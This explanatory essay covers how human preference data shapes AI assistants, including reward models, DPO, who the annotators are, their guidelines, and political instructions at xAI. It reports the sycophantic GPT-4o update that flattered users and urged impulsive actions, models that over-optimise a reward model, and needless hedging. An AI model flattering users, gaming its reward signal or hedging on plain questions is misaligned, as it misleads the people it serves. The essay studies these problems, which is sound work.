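# Whose values are encoded in the human preference data used to train AI systems

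## What is preference data, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI system a judge preferred, or how highly the judge rated them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, and none of its training so far was aimed at making its answers kind rather than curt. Developers then use preference data to teach the model to answer questions, and to do so in ways that judges prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the judges' choices and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

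The people who make the judgements are called annotators. They may be contractors, crowdworkers, experts, volunteers or ordinary users, and paid annotators usually follow written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries and general assistants. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, but the resulting model depends on the judgement of the particular people consulted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed a training procedure that became the foundation for later work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote that it aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

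### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates differences of style with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A sympathises and suggests one practice run, one or two main points and some rest. Answer B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Both give much the same advice. An annotator comparing the two might pick A.

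The dataset contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some interfaces let annotators mark how much better the chosen answer is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The dataset also leaves out the annotator's reason. She may have picked A for its warmth, for its length, or because she once froze on a stage herself. The label shows only that she preferred A to B, so A may not be a good answer.

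Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons like this one to build InstructGPT, the model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. They first trained the base model GPT-3 on example answers that their contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. They then showed annotators between four and nine model answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in this set gave many more comparisons than that. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. The final stage used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

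In that last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators. It generalises from their comparisons to score answers that nobody compared. If annotators preferred warm answers like A in thousands of comparisons, the reward model will probably score a warm reply to a different worry, such as one about a medical test, above a brisk one, and the trained model will gradually become warmer in general.

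### How choices become scores

To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* explains it by analogy with games: a player's ability is fixed, any single game is partly luck, and enough results allow an estimate of everyone's ability. In this 2024 paper's analogy the answers take the place of the players, and the annotators' choices are the results. In symbols:

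P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 75% of choices go to the warm reply, the odds in its favour are three to one, and the gap between the scores must be ln 3, about 1.1, since exp(-1.1) is about 1/3 and 1/(1 + 1/3) is 0.75. A 90% preference would need a gap of ln 9, about 2.2. Because only the gap affects the probability, scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 101.1 and 100, so a score on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on deep learning, accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons and not an absolute measuring device.

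Training finds the scores by penalising bad predictions. For each recorded pair, the formula gives a probability to the annotator's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is close to zero if the reward model rated the choice as very likely and large if it rated the choice as unlikely. When A and B have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 for either choice. Suppose three choices in four go to A. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.29 for each choice of A and 1.39 for each choice of B, which averages 0.56. Widening the gap to 3 brings the loss for A close to zero but raises the loss for B to 3.05, and the average rises to 0.80. The average is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Given enough labels, the reward model therefore learns the proportion in which annotators split. When a pair has only one label, widening the gap in favour of the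 chosen option always lowers the loss for that pair, so labels on other, similar pairs have to limit the gap.

A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that annotators compared. A language model trained only to maximize the reward model's score can end up producing odd text that scores well but that no annotator would choose. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of its starting point (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A number called β sets the penalty's weight.

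Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the ideal solution to this trade-off in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gave the brisk reply twice as often as the warm one, and the warm reply scores 1.1 higher, then setting β to 1 triples the odds of the warm reply, which now appears three times for every two appearances of the brisk one. Setting β to 0.1 raises the odds by a factor of about 59,000, so the model almost always gives the warm reply, even though annotators preferred it only three to one. An answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, whatever its score.

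Rafailov and colleagues then inverted the formula so that the scores could be calculated from the trained model. The implied score of an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the common term cancels. Developers can therefore compute the loss from the language model and a frozen copy of its starting point, without a separate reward model or fresh answers generated during training. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO spread through openly published training recipes from late 2023. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences,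 but the scores are now implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

### What the method takes for granted

Learning from preference data rests on three assumptions, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The first is that each annotator has a preference about the answers, and the second is that the annotation task captures it. The third is that combining the labels of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal, which treats disagreement as noise. The paper treats these assumptions as a fair approximation when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. Judgements about political neutrality, harm or emotional support are harder cases,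 because behavioural research gives reason to doubt that people always have stable preferences about them.

Annotators could have chosen the warm reply 75% of the time for several reasons. Every annotator might lean mildly toward A, or three quarters might firmly prefer A while the rest just as firmly prefer B. Some might have no view and pick whichever answer came first. All of these cases produce the same gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if one annotator chooses an option in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. But they object that the statistical model cannot distinguish such a preference from the lack of one, or from the effects of wording and order.

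Bradley-Terry also assumes that choices follow a single scale. But a person may prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the model.

### A model of which judge?

A reward model is a model of a human judge only in the sense that it predicts which answer the judge would pick. Any model of a judge has to describe both what the judge favours and how the judge's choices reveal those preferences. The reward model learns what the judge favours during training, but developers fix the link between preferences and choices in advance when they adopt the Bradley-Terry curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that other curves, which represent other kinds of noise in people's choices, would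 give a different training objective.

InstructGPT's reward model also learned a composite of its annotators' preferences, because its input was a prompt and an answer, with no indication of who was judging. It predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (72.6%). When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose labels were not used in training, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. This is some evidence that the models did not merely memorise individual preferences, but all the annotators came from the same hired team, so it doesn't tell us much about how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

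One should be careful about what such a predictor has learned, because three different things can lie behind a choice. A preference is what a person would rather have. A judgement by a given standard is a verdict on which answer better meets a criterion, whoever set the criterion. A value, in the sense that matters here, is something the person holds to be good or important. (Reinforcement learning also uses "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always keep the two senses apart.)

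Suppose a user asks for a job application letter claiming a degree that the user does not have, and an annotator ranks three answers:

- a polished letter that includes the false degree;
- a very funny letter that nobody could send;
- a letter that leaves the degree out and makes the most of the user's experience.

Suppose an annotator compares a funny job application letter, a polished one that claims a false degree, and an honest one. She prefers reading the funny letter. She judges the polished letter to be the best because her guidelines put helpfulness to the user first. But she also thinks people should not lie to get jobs, so only the honest letter is acceptable by her values. The dataset ranks the letter with the false degree first, so anyone who inferred her values from it would conclude the opposite of what she believes.

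During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An annotator who followed both instructions could rank the same answers in opposite ways without any change in what she valued. Often, though, all three criteria favor the same answer, as when one answer is clear and correct and the other is garbled.

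### The place of preference data in 2026

Preference data was central to the InstructGPT recipe, but by 2026 it is one of several training signals. When a result can be checked, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs correctly. This kind of reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing used to train new models. For requests that are only partly checkable, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits, which requires exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods and also includes more subjective criteria such as engaging language. A language model typically drafts the rubric, and a model can also grade the responses. Models also produce preference labels in place of people, which is known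 as AI feedback. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the leading systems.

Developers still use preference data where no external check can settle which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Even DeepSeek R1, a model known for its training on checkable problems, has a final training stage that mixes verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. The question of whose values the data encodes therefore matters almost as much when preference data makes up a smaller share of training, since a program cannot check contested matters of tone, tact and harm. Rubrics and AI labels also depend on human judgment, through the people who write the criteria and the data that shaped the model applying them.

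Values can enter this process through the annotators, their instructions, the aggregation of their choices and the base model. An annotator who finds sympathy from a machine patronising would have picked the brisk reply. Guidelines that reward brevity might have led the first annotator to pick it too. Aggregation combines everyone's choices into one set of scores, so the quarter who favoured the brisk reply only somewhat narrow the gap between the two replies. The base model affects several steps. In InstructGPT, models derived from GPT-3 wrote the answers that annotators compared, the reward model was also built from GPT-3, and the penalty kept the finished model close to a lightly trained version of GPT-3.

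## Who supplies the judgements?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the small groups of people whose choices had trained their early assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and at one stage of Anthropic's project roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced most of the data. Developers now also draw on large workforces of professionals, on the users of their products and on other AI models, and outsiders know much less than they did about who is judging.

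### The annotators of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues recruited InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. To screen candidates, the researchers asked them to mark which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual or political, for example) and to rank model answers by quality. They looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgements on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, for which the researchers looked for a grade of six out of seven. They treated both thresholds as soft cutoffs. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wrote that they asked this because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

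Two of these tests measured agreement with OpenAI's staff. A candidate who disagreed after careful thought would have scored no better than a careless one, so the researchers' outlook probably influenced the data through hiring. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did (77.3% against 72.6%). The screening also concentrated on sensitive material, which appeared in only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts.

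Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. The respondents were younger and better educated than the general public, but half the team did not reply, and the survey doesn't show how many comparisons each person made.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged how narrow this group was. They included themselves in the "specific group" behind InstructGPT because they wrote the guidelines and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. They also pointed to OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts and mostly came off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. They did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. Because of cost, usually only one contractor judged each comparison,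 so the data contained little evidence of where annotators differed.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its annotators. The researchers invited US-based workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought their data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They then identified the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They also hired freelancers on Upwork, but MTurk supplied most of the data throughout.

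Anthropic's datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people had made 80% of them, they would have averaged about 6,500 each. The pool changed during the project, so the true figures will differ, but at a similar scale one person's dislike of chatty answers could affect thousands of labels. The same people also wrote the prompts, so they chose the topics as well as the winning answers.

Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement with the company. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor. (OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among annotators, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the workers were careless or whether they held different views from the researchers and Anthropic's method kept those views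 in the data.

### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert, and developers commonly reach them through data vendors. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. The developer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early weeks for calibration, when the developer can expect to discard more of the data for poor quality. Because the developer decides what counts as poor quality, annotators who disagree with its standards are likely to have less influence on the remaining data.

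Many of these workers have professional credentials. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that place coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists with companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. An AI interviewer assesses applicants' answers, pace, enunciation and filler words. This could favour fluent speakers of standard English over people with the same expertise who speak differently.

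Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, a figure reported in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine. According to the report, chatbots trained on simple ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. A former journalist, called Katya in the report, joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Such data probably reflects the norms of an occupation more than anyone's personal taste.

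Katya's next assignment was closer to ordinary preference data. She assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, checking whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English, and Katya decided for them whether the tone was right.

### How working conditions can affect judgements

Annotation is usually paid work, and there is more evidence about its conditions than about how they affect the labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, reports a survey of 160 US data workers that the union's members conducted with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Among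 workers with a target time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. These are workers' own reports, collected by organisations that campaign on the issue, and some respondents rate search results rather than chatbot answers.

Contractors with credentials can face similar pressure. A communications specialist told bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. But in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed, although they were answering the people who had hired them.

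None of this shows that people choose different answers when they are paid less or have less time. The closest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, while MTurk workers produced data much faster. But they were describing the conversations, not the workers' choices between answers, and the two platforms differ in more than pay. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken links. Someone working quickly might well skip checking a link, but Bai and colleagues had not expected workers to do much fact-checking anyway.

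There are still good reasons to expect some effects. Paying by the task rewards speed, and a hurried annotator can assess an answer's length, layout and confidence faster than its accuracy. If a reviewer can reject a label or withhold the pay for it, the safest choice is the one the annotator thinks the reviewer would make. An annotator who finds the sympathetic reply to the nervous presenter patronising may still pick it because she knows that reviewers like warmth, in which case her label reflects her guess about the client's taste.

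Dependence on a vendor could have a similar effect. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started and was then cancelled, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Someone in that position has little reason to argue with guidelines she thinks are wrong. If this is common, hiring annotators from more countries and backgrounds may diversify the labels less than hoped, because they are all trying to satisfy the same client.

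### Users and volunteers

Some judges are unpaid. Chatbot users can give an answer a thumbs up or down, and sometimes they can pick the better of two answers. On public voting sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), volunteers compare answers from different models. Lambert notes that developers may train on feedback from their applications or use it only to compare models, depending on the application.

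Unlike contractors, users know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had to infer this from the prompt and could get it wrong. But users may also favour replies that agree with them. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. The concern is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth.

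In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

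Before the launch, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. The company gave no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

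The case also shows how much the developer still decides when the judges are users. People had rated the new version well, but OpenAI withdrew it because it went against the Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. There is a good argument for withdrawing it, since what pleases someone in the moment may not serve them over months. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes this argument, saying the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also concedes that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Adding more raters does not solve that problem if their ratings all go into one default.

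### When a model does the judging

Human labels are expensive and hard to collect, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, a language model rated several answers to each prompt. Developers can turn ratings like these into preference data by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower one. They can also create some preference data without a judge. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask for the poem without that rule, and record the first poem as the better answer to the full request.

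When a model acts as judge, part of its outlook comes from the prompt. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces a prompt that calls the model an "expert rater" of harmful responses and tells it to consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". Another prompt asks which of two answers Reddit readers would be more likely to upvote. There the model is predicting the taste of a particular group, and developers can check its predictions against real votes. Developers also chose the criteria for the harm task, but words such as "offensive" and "modesty" can be read in many ways, and the model has to interpret them using what it learned in its own training.

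That training may well have included preference data. Suppose annotators at one company taught a model to favour warm replies, and a second company then uses that model as a judge. The annotators' taste will affect the second company's model, even though they never saw the answers it was trained on. AI labels therefore still have human sources, but these are harder to trace. AI labels can also hide disagreement. If a quarter of people prefer the brisk reply and the judge picks the warm one every time, the labels don't record the minority's preference.

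Machine judges still have some merit. In Bai and colleagues' sample of 320 examples, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although its human labels came from crowdworkers. A model that learns from many thousands of choices can average out individual lapses. But agreement was measured against the judgement of Anthropic's staff, so the result doesn't show that the model represented the workers, or anyone else, more fairly.

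AI judgements can also get into data that developers believe is human, because a dataset would record an annotator's label as human even if it came from a chatbot. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) cites a study that, according to its title, found that crowdworkers "widely use large language models for text production tasks". Annotators have less to gain from a chatbot when choosing between two answers, since that takes only a click. They are more likely to be tempted when they have to write criteria, or compare two long technical answers within a time limit.

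### What developers disclose

Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets that a developer has released alongside its models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. One obstacle is that vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the data.

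OpenAI's fairly candid account lists several things it considers when choosing reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, but does not give their weights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strongly user ratings influenced the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. The workers may know even less. According to 凤凰网, Katya's managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that users have no way of knowing who the annotators are or what biases they may have.

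Academic researchers often leave out the same information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 often underreport annotators' pay, demographics and training. The paper does not treat a missing detail as evidence that, say, nobody trained the annotators. Similarly, an AI company's silence about wages doesn't show that they were low. But for most leading models, outsiders cannot establish how many people judged the answers, where they lived, or what share of the labels came from machines.

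*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that transparency rules should explicitly require companies to disclose the "ghost work" behind their training data, citing existing supply-chain laws such as California's. The purpose is to protect workers, including Kenyan annotators who do traumatising work without job security. A rule written for that purpose might reveal wages and hours. To trace whose values the data reflects, researchers would also need to know who the annotators were and how many judgements each made.

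## What do the instructions to annotators decide?

An annotator's employer usually tells her what counts as a better answer instead of just letting her pick the one she likes. It also gives her a form to fill in and may show her how it judged some examples itself. Two companies could therefore hire the same person, show her the same two answers and record opposite preferences.

### How three developers defined a better answer

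OpenAI published long extracts from its guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation. In them, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer is clear and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A harmless answer doesn't denigrate groups, promote crime or damage institutions that people's wellbeing depends on. The football and Clinton examples leave little to argue about, but damage to institutions is harder to judge. If a user requests a pamphlet against the central bank, the annotator has to decide whether the pamphlet would harm such an institution or improve it.

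In the extracts, when the three criteria conflicted, annotators were to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. A more helpful answer could still win if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided that the task was not a high-stakes one such as therapy or a loan application. For example, a lively advert that calls a herbal tea the cosiest cup in town could beat a dull, accurate one. But if the lively advert claims that the tea cures insomnia, it is giving medical advice, and the dull one should win. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, a test that probably favours politeness over argument.

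Annotators labelling the training data, however, had put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones, and noted that different applications carry different risks. The resulting model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. We would expect this if annotators put helpfulness first, but without a second model trained on labels that followed the opposite order, we can't tell how much the order mattered.

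A smaller instruction, to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty), may have had a more visible effect. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT output an answer that called the result impossible to predict accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly from this instruction to annotators, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, because a reward model that learns to score cautious answers highly on hard questions could easily do the same on easy ones.

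OpenAI's categories also reached annotators through the form they filled in. Before ranking the answers to a prompt, annotators rated each one from 1 to 7 and ticked "yes" or "no" for a list of questions, such as whether it denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgement. "Protected class" is a term from American discrimination law, and many of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The list had no box for blasphemy or disrespect towards parents. An annotator who cared about these could still mark an answer down, but nobody reading the data would know why. OpenAI had earlier used a general box for "potentially harmful" answers, but dropped it because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

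Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words. They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful.

The task also determined which answer workers chose. In some conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Each conversation continued from the chosen answer, so those in which workers provoked the model tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead.

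Reward models trained mainly on one of these two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned only to reward assistance will tend to score the answer that helps with the robbery higher, so it picks the right answer less than half the time. The same workforce supplied both kinds of data, so the difference probably came more from the task and the conversations it produced than from the workers' own values. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved the problem.

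*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked annotators about specific rules for its chatbot Sparrow, such as a ban on offering financial advice. In one task, annotators received a single rule, chose a topic on which Sparrow might break it, and tried to steer an otherwise reasonable conversation towards a violation. In a separate task, they marked whether a reply needed outside knowledge and whether its claims were plausible and supported, then chose the answer they preferred. Marking these things first may have made them pay more attention to evidence.

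Narrow rules keep some disagreements out of the data. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot should give financial advice can still agree on whether it did, and the people who wrote the rule have already decided whether it should. Other rules, such as one against threatening statements, leave more to the annotator because people can disagree about what counts as a threat.

### Guidelines that take political positions

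The clearest reports of openly political guidelines concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its annotators "AI tutors". According to a Business Insider investigation cited in Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, also citing Business Insider, says tutors were told to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

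Both accounts depend on Business Insider's reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Snoswell mentions no confirmation by xAI. Musk has, however, publicly complained that Grok is too "woke", and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. One prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

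The New York Times tested these system prompts by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different versions xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The shifts to the right were most common on government and the economy, and those to the left on social issues such as abortion. The test shows that a developer's written instructions can change a model's political answers, though not always in the direction the developer wants. The reporters varied the system prompts and not the preference data, so the test isn't evidence about the tutors.

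Two of the instructions that Snoswell relays from xAI's onboarding documents can also conflict. Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A argues that it is, because the pleasure of a meal doesn't justify the animal's suffering. Answer B sets out the arguments on each side and leaves the decision to the user. The annotator is a vegetarian who finds the case against meat overwhelming. She should pick B if her guidelines only forbid imposing an opinion and A if they only forbid false balance, even though her view of meat is the same in both cases.

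The rule against false balance also gives more weight to her own view, because she has to decide whether both sides have merit before she can apply it. A colleague who thinks they do would pick B under the same rule. Both of them would pick B under the rule against imposing opinions, so the data would not show their disagreement.

### Are annotators assistants, witnesses or legislators?

Developers often don't say why an annotator's choice should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority of their own.

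These roles differ in what the designers should do when they disagree with a label. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them. If annotators are providing evidence, the designers have a reason to doubt their own view, although better evidence may outweigh the label. If annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to act on the label even if they still think it is wrong. By this test, OpenAI treated its users' ratings as evidence when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it decided that other considerations outweighed them.

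Each role calls for different annotators and a different response to disagreement. Coyne separates evidence about the world from evidence about what a community thinks.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that suits it | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As noise, so one overall verdict is usually enough |
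| Evidence about the world | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | As error, so one overall verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information, so the data should keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this answer? | As a dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

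An unrepresentative workforce is therefore not always a fault. If annotators are there to reproduce the designers' judgement, we should expect them to resemble the designers. Hiring a more diverse workforce and then training everyone to agree with the company would not answer the objection that a company shouldn't impose its own judgement.

The case for a single verdict on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one person. Three such annotators who are each right 70% of the time will produce a correct majority about 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if annotators make the same mistakes, for example because they all trust confident answers.

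Authority is the hardest role to defend. Coyne accepts that the job alone gives an individual annotator no authority. A group might have some if it were randomly chosen and representative, and if the company agreed to be bound by it, which would make it a sort of "mini-legislature". One objection is that annotators can hardly have authority over a company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but the law often protects agencies from the governments that created them. A company that can quietly discard labels it dislikes has not given annotators much authority.

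Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and both Anthropic's project and Sparrow as evidence, but InstructGPT and Sparrow don't fit these classes neatly. Ouyang and colleagues counted their own preferences as only one of several influences on InstructGPT. Sparrow's annotators gave evidence about whether it had broken a rule, but DeepMind set the rules. Coyne describes Constitutional AI, in which a language model applies written principles to answers, as partly extension because the designers choose the principles. By the same reasoning, Sparrow seems to be partly extension too.

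Annotators working on the same dataset can also take on different roles. OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne objects that the annotators could not tell whose standard to use. One might apply company policy while another followed her conscience. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. All 19 respondents to OpenAI's survey said the instructions made their task clear. This is some evidence against him, although two people can each find an instruction clear and still read it differently.

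Coyne recommends collecting separate data for different kinds of question. He would let the company decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and use evidence about facts to check a medication dose. He would use evidence about a community's views to decide whether a chatbot may repeat offensive words from popular songs, because that depends on community standards. For political controversies he favours authority. His example is whether a model should name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. However, a representative group could vote for silence about a plain fact, and it's not obvious why election results should be treated differently from medication doses. Separate datasets also leave open how much each should count in the finished model, as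 Coyne acknowledges.

### Hiring for agreement

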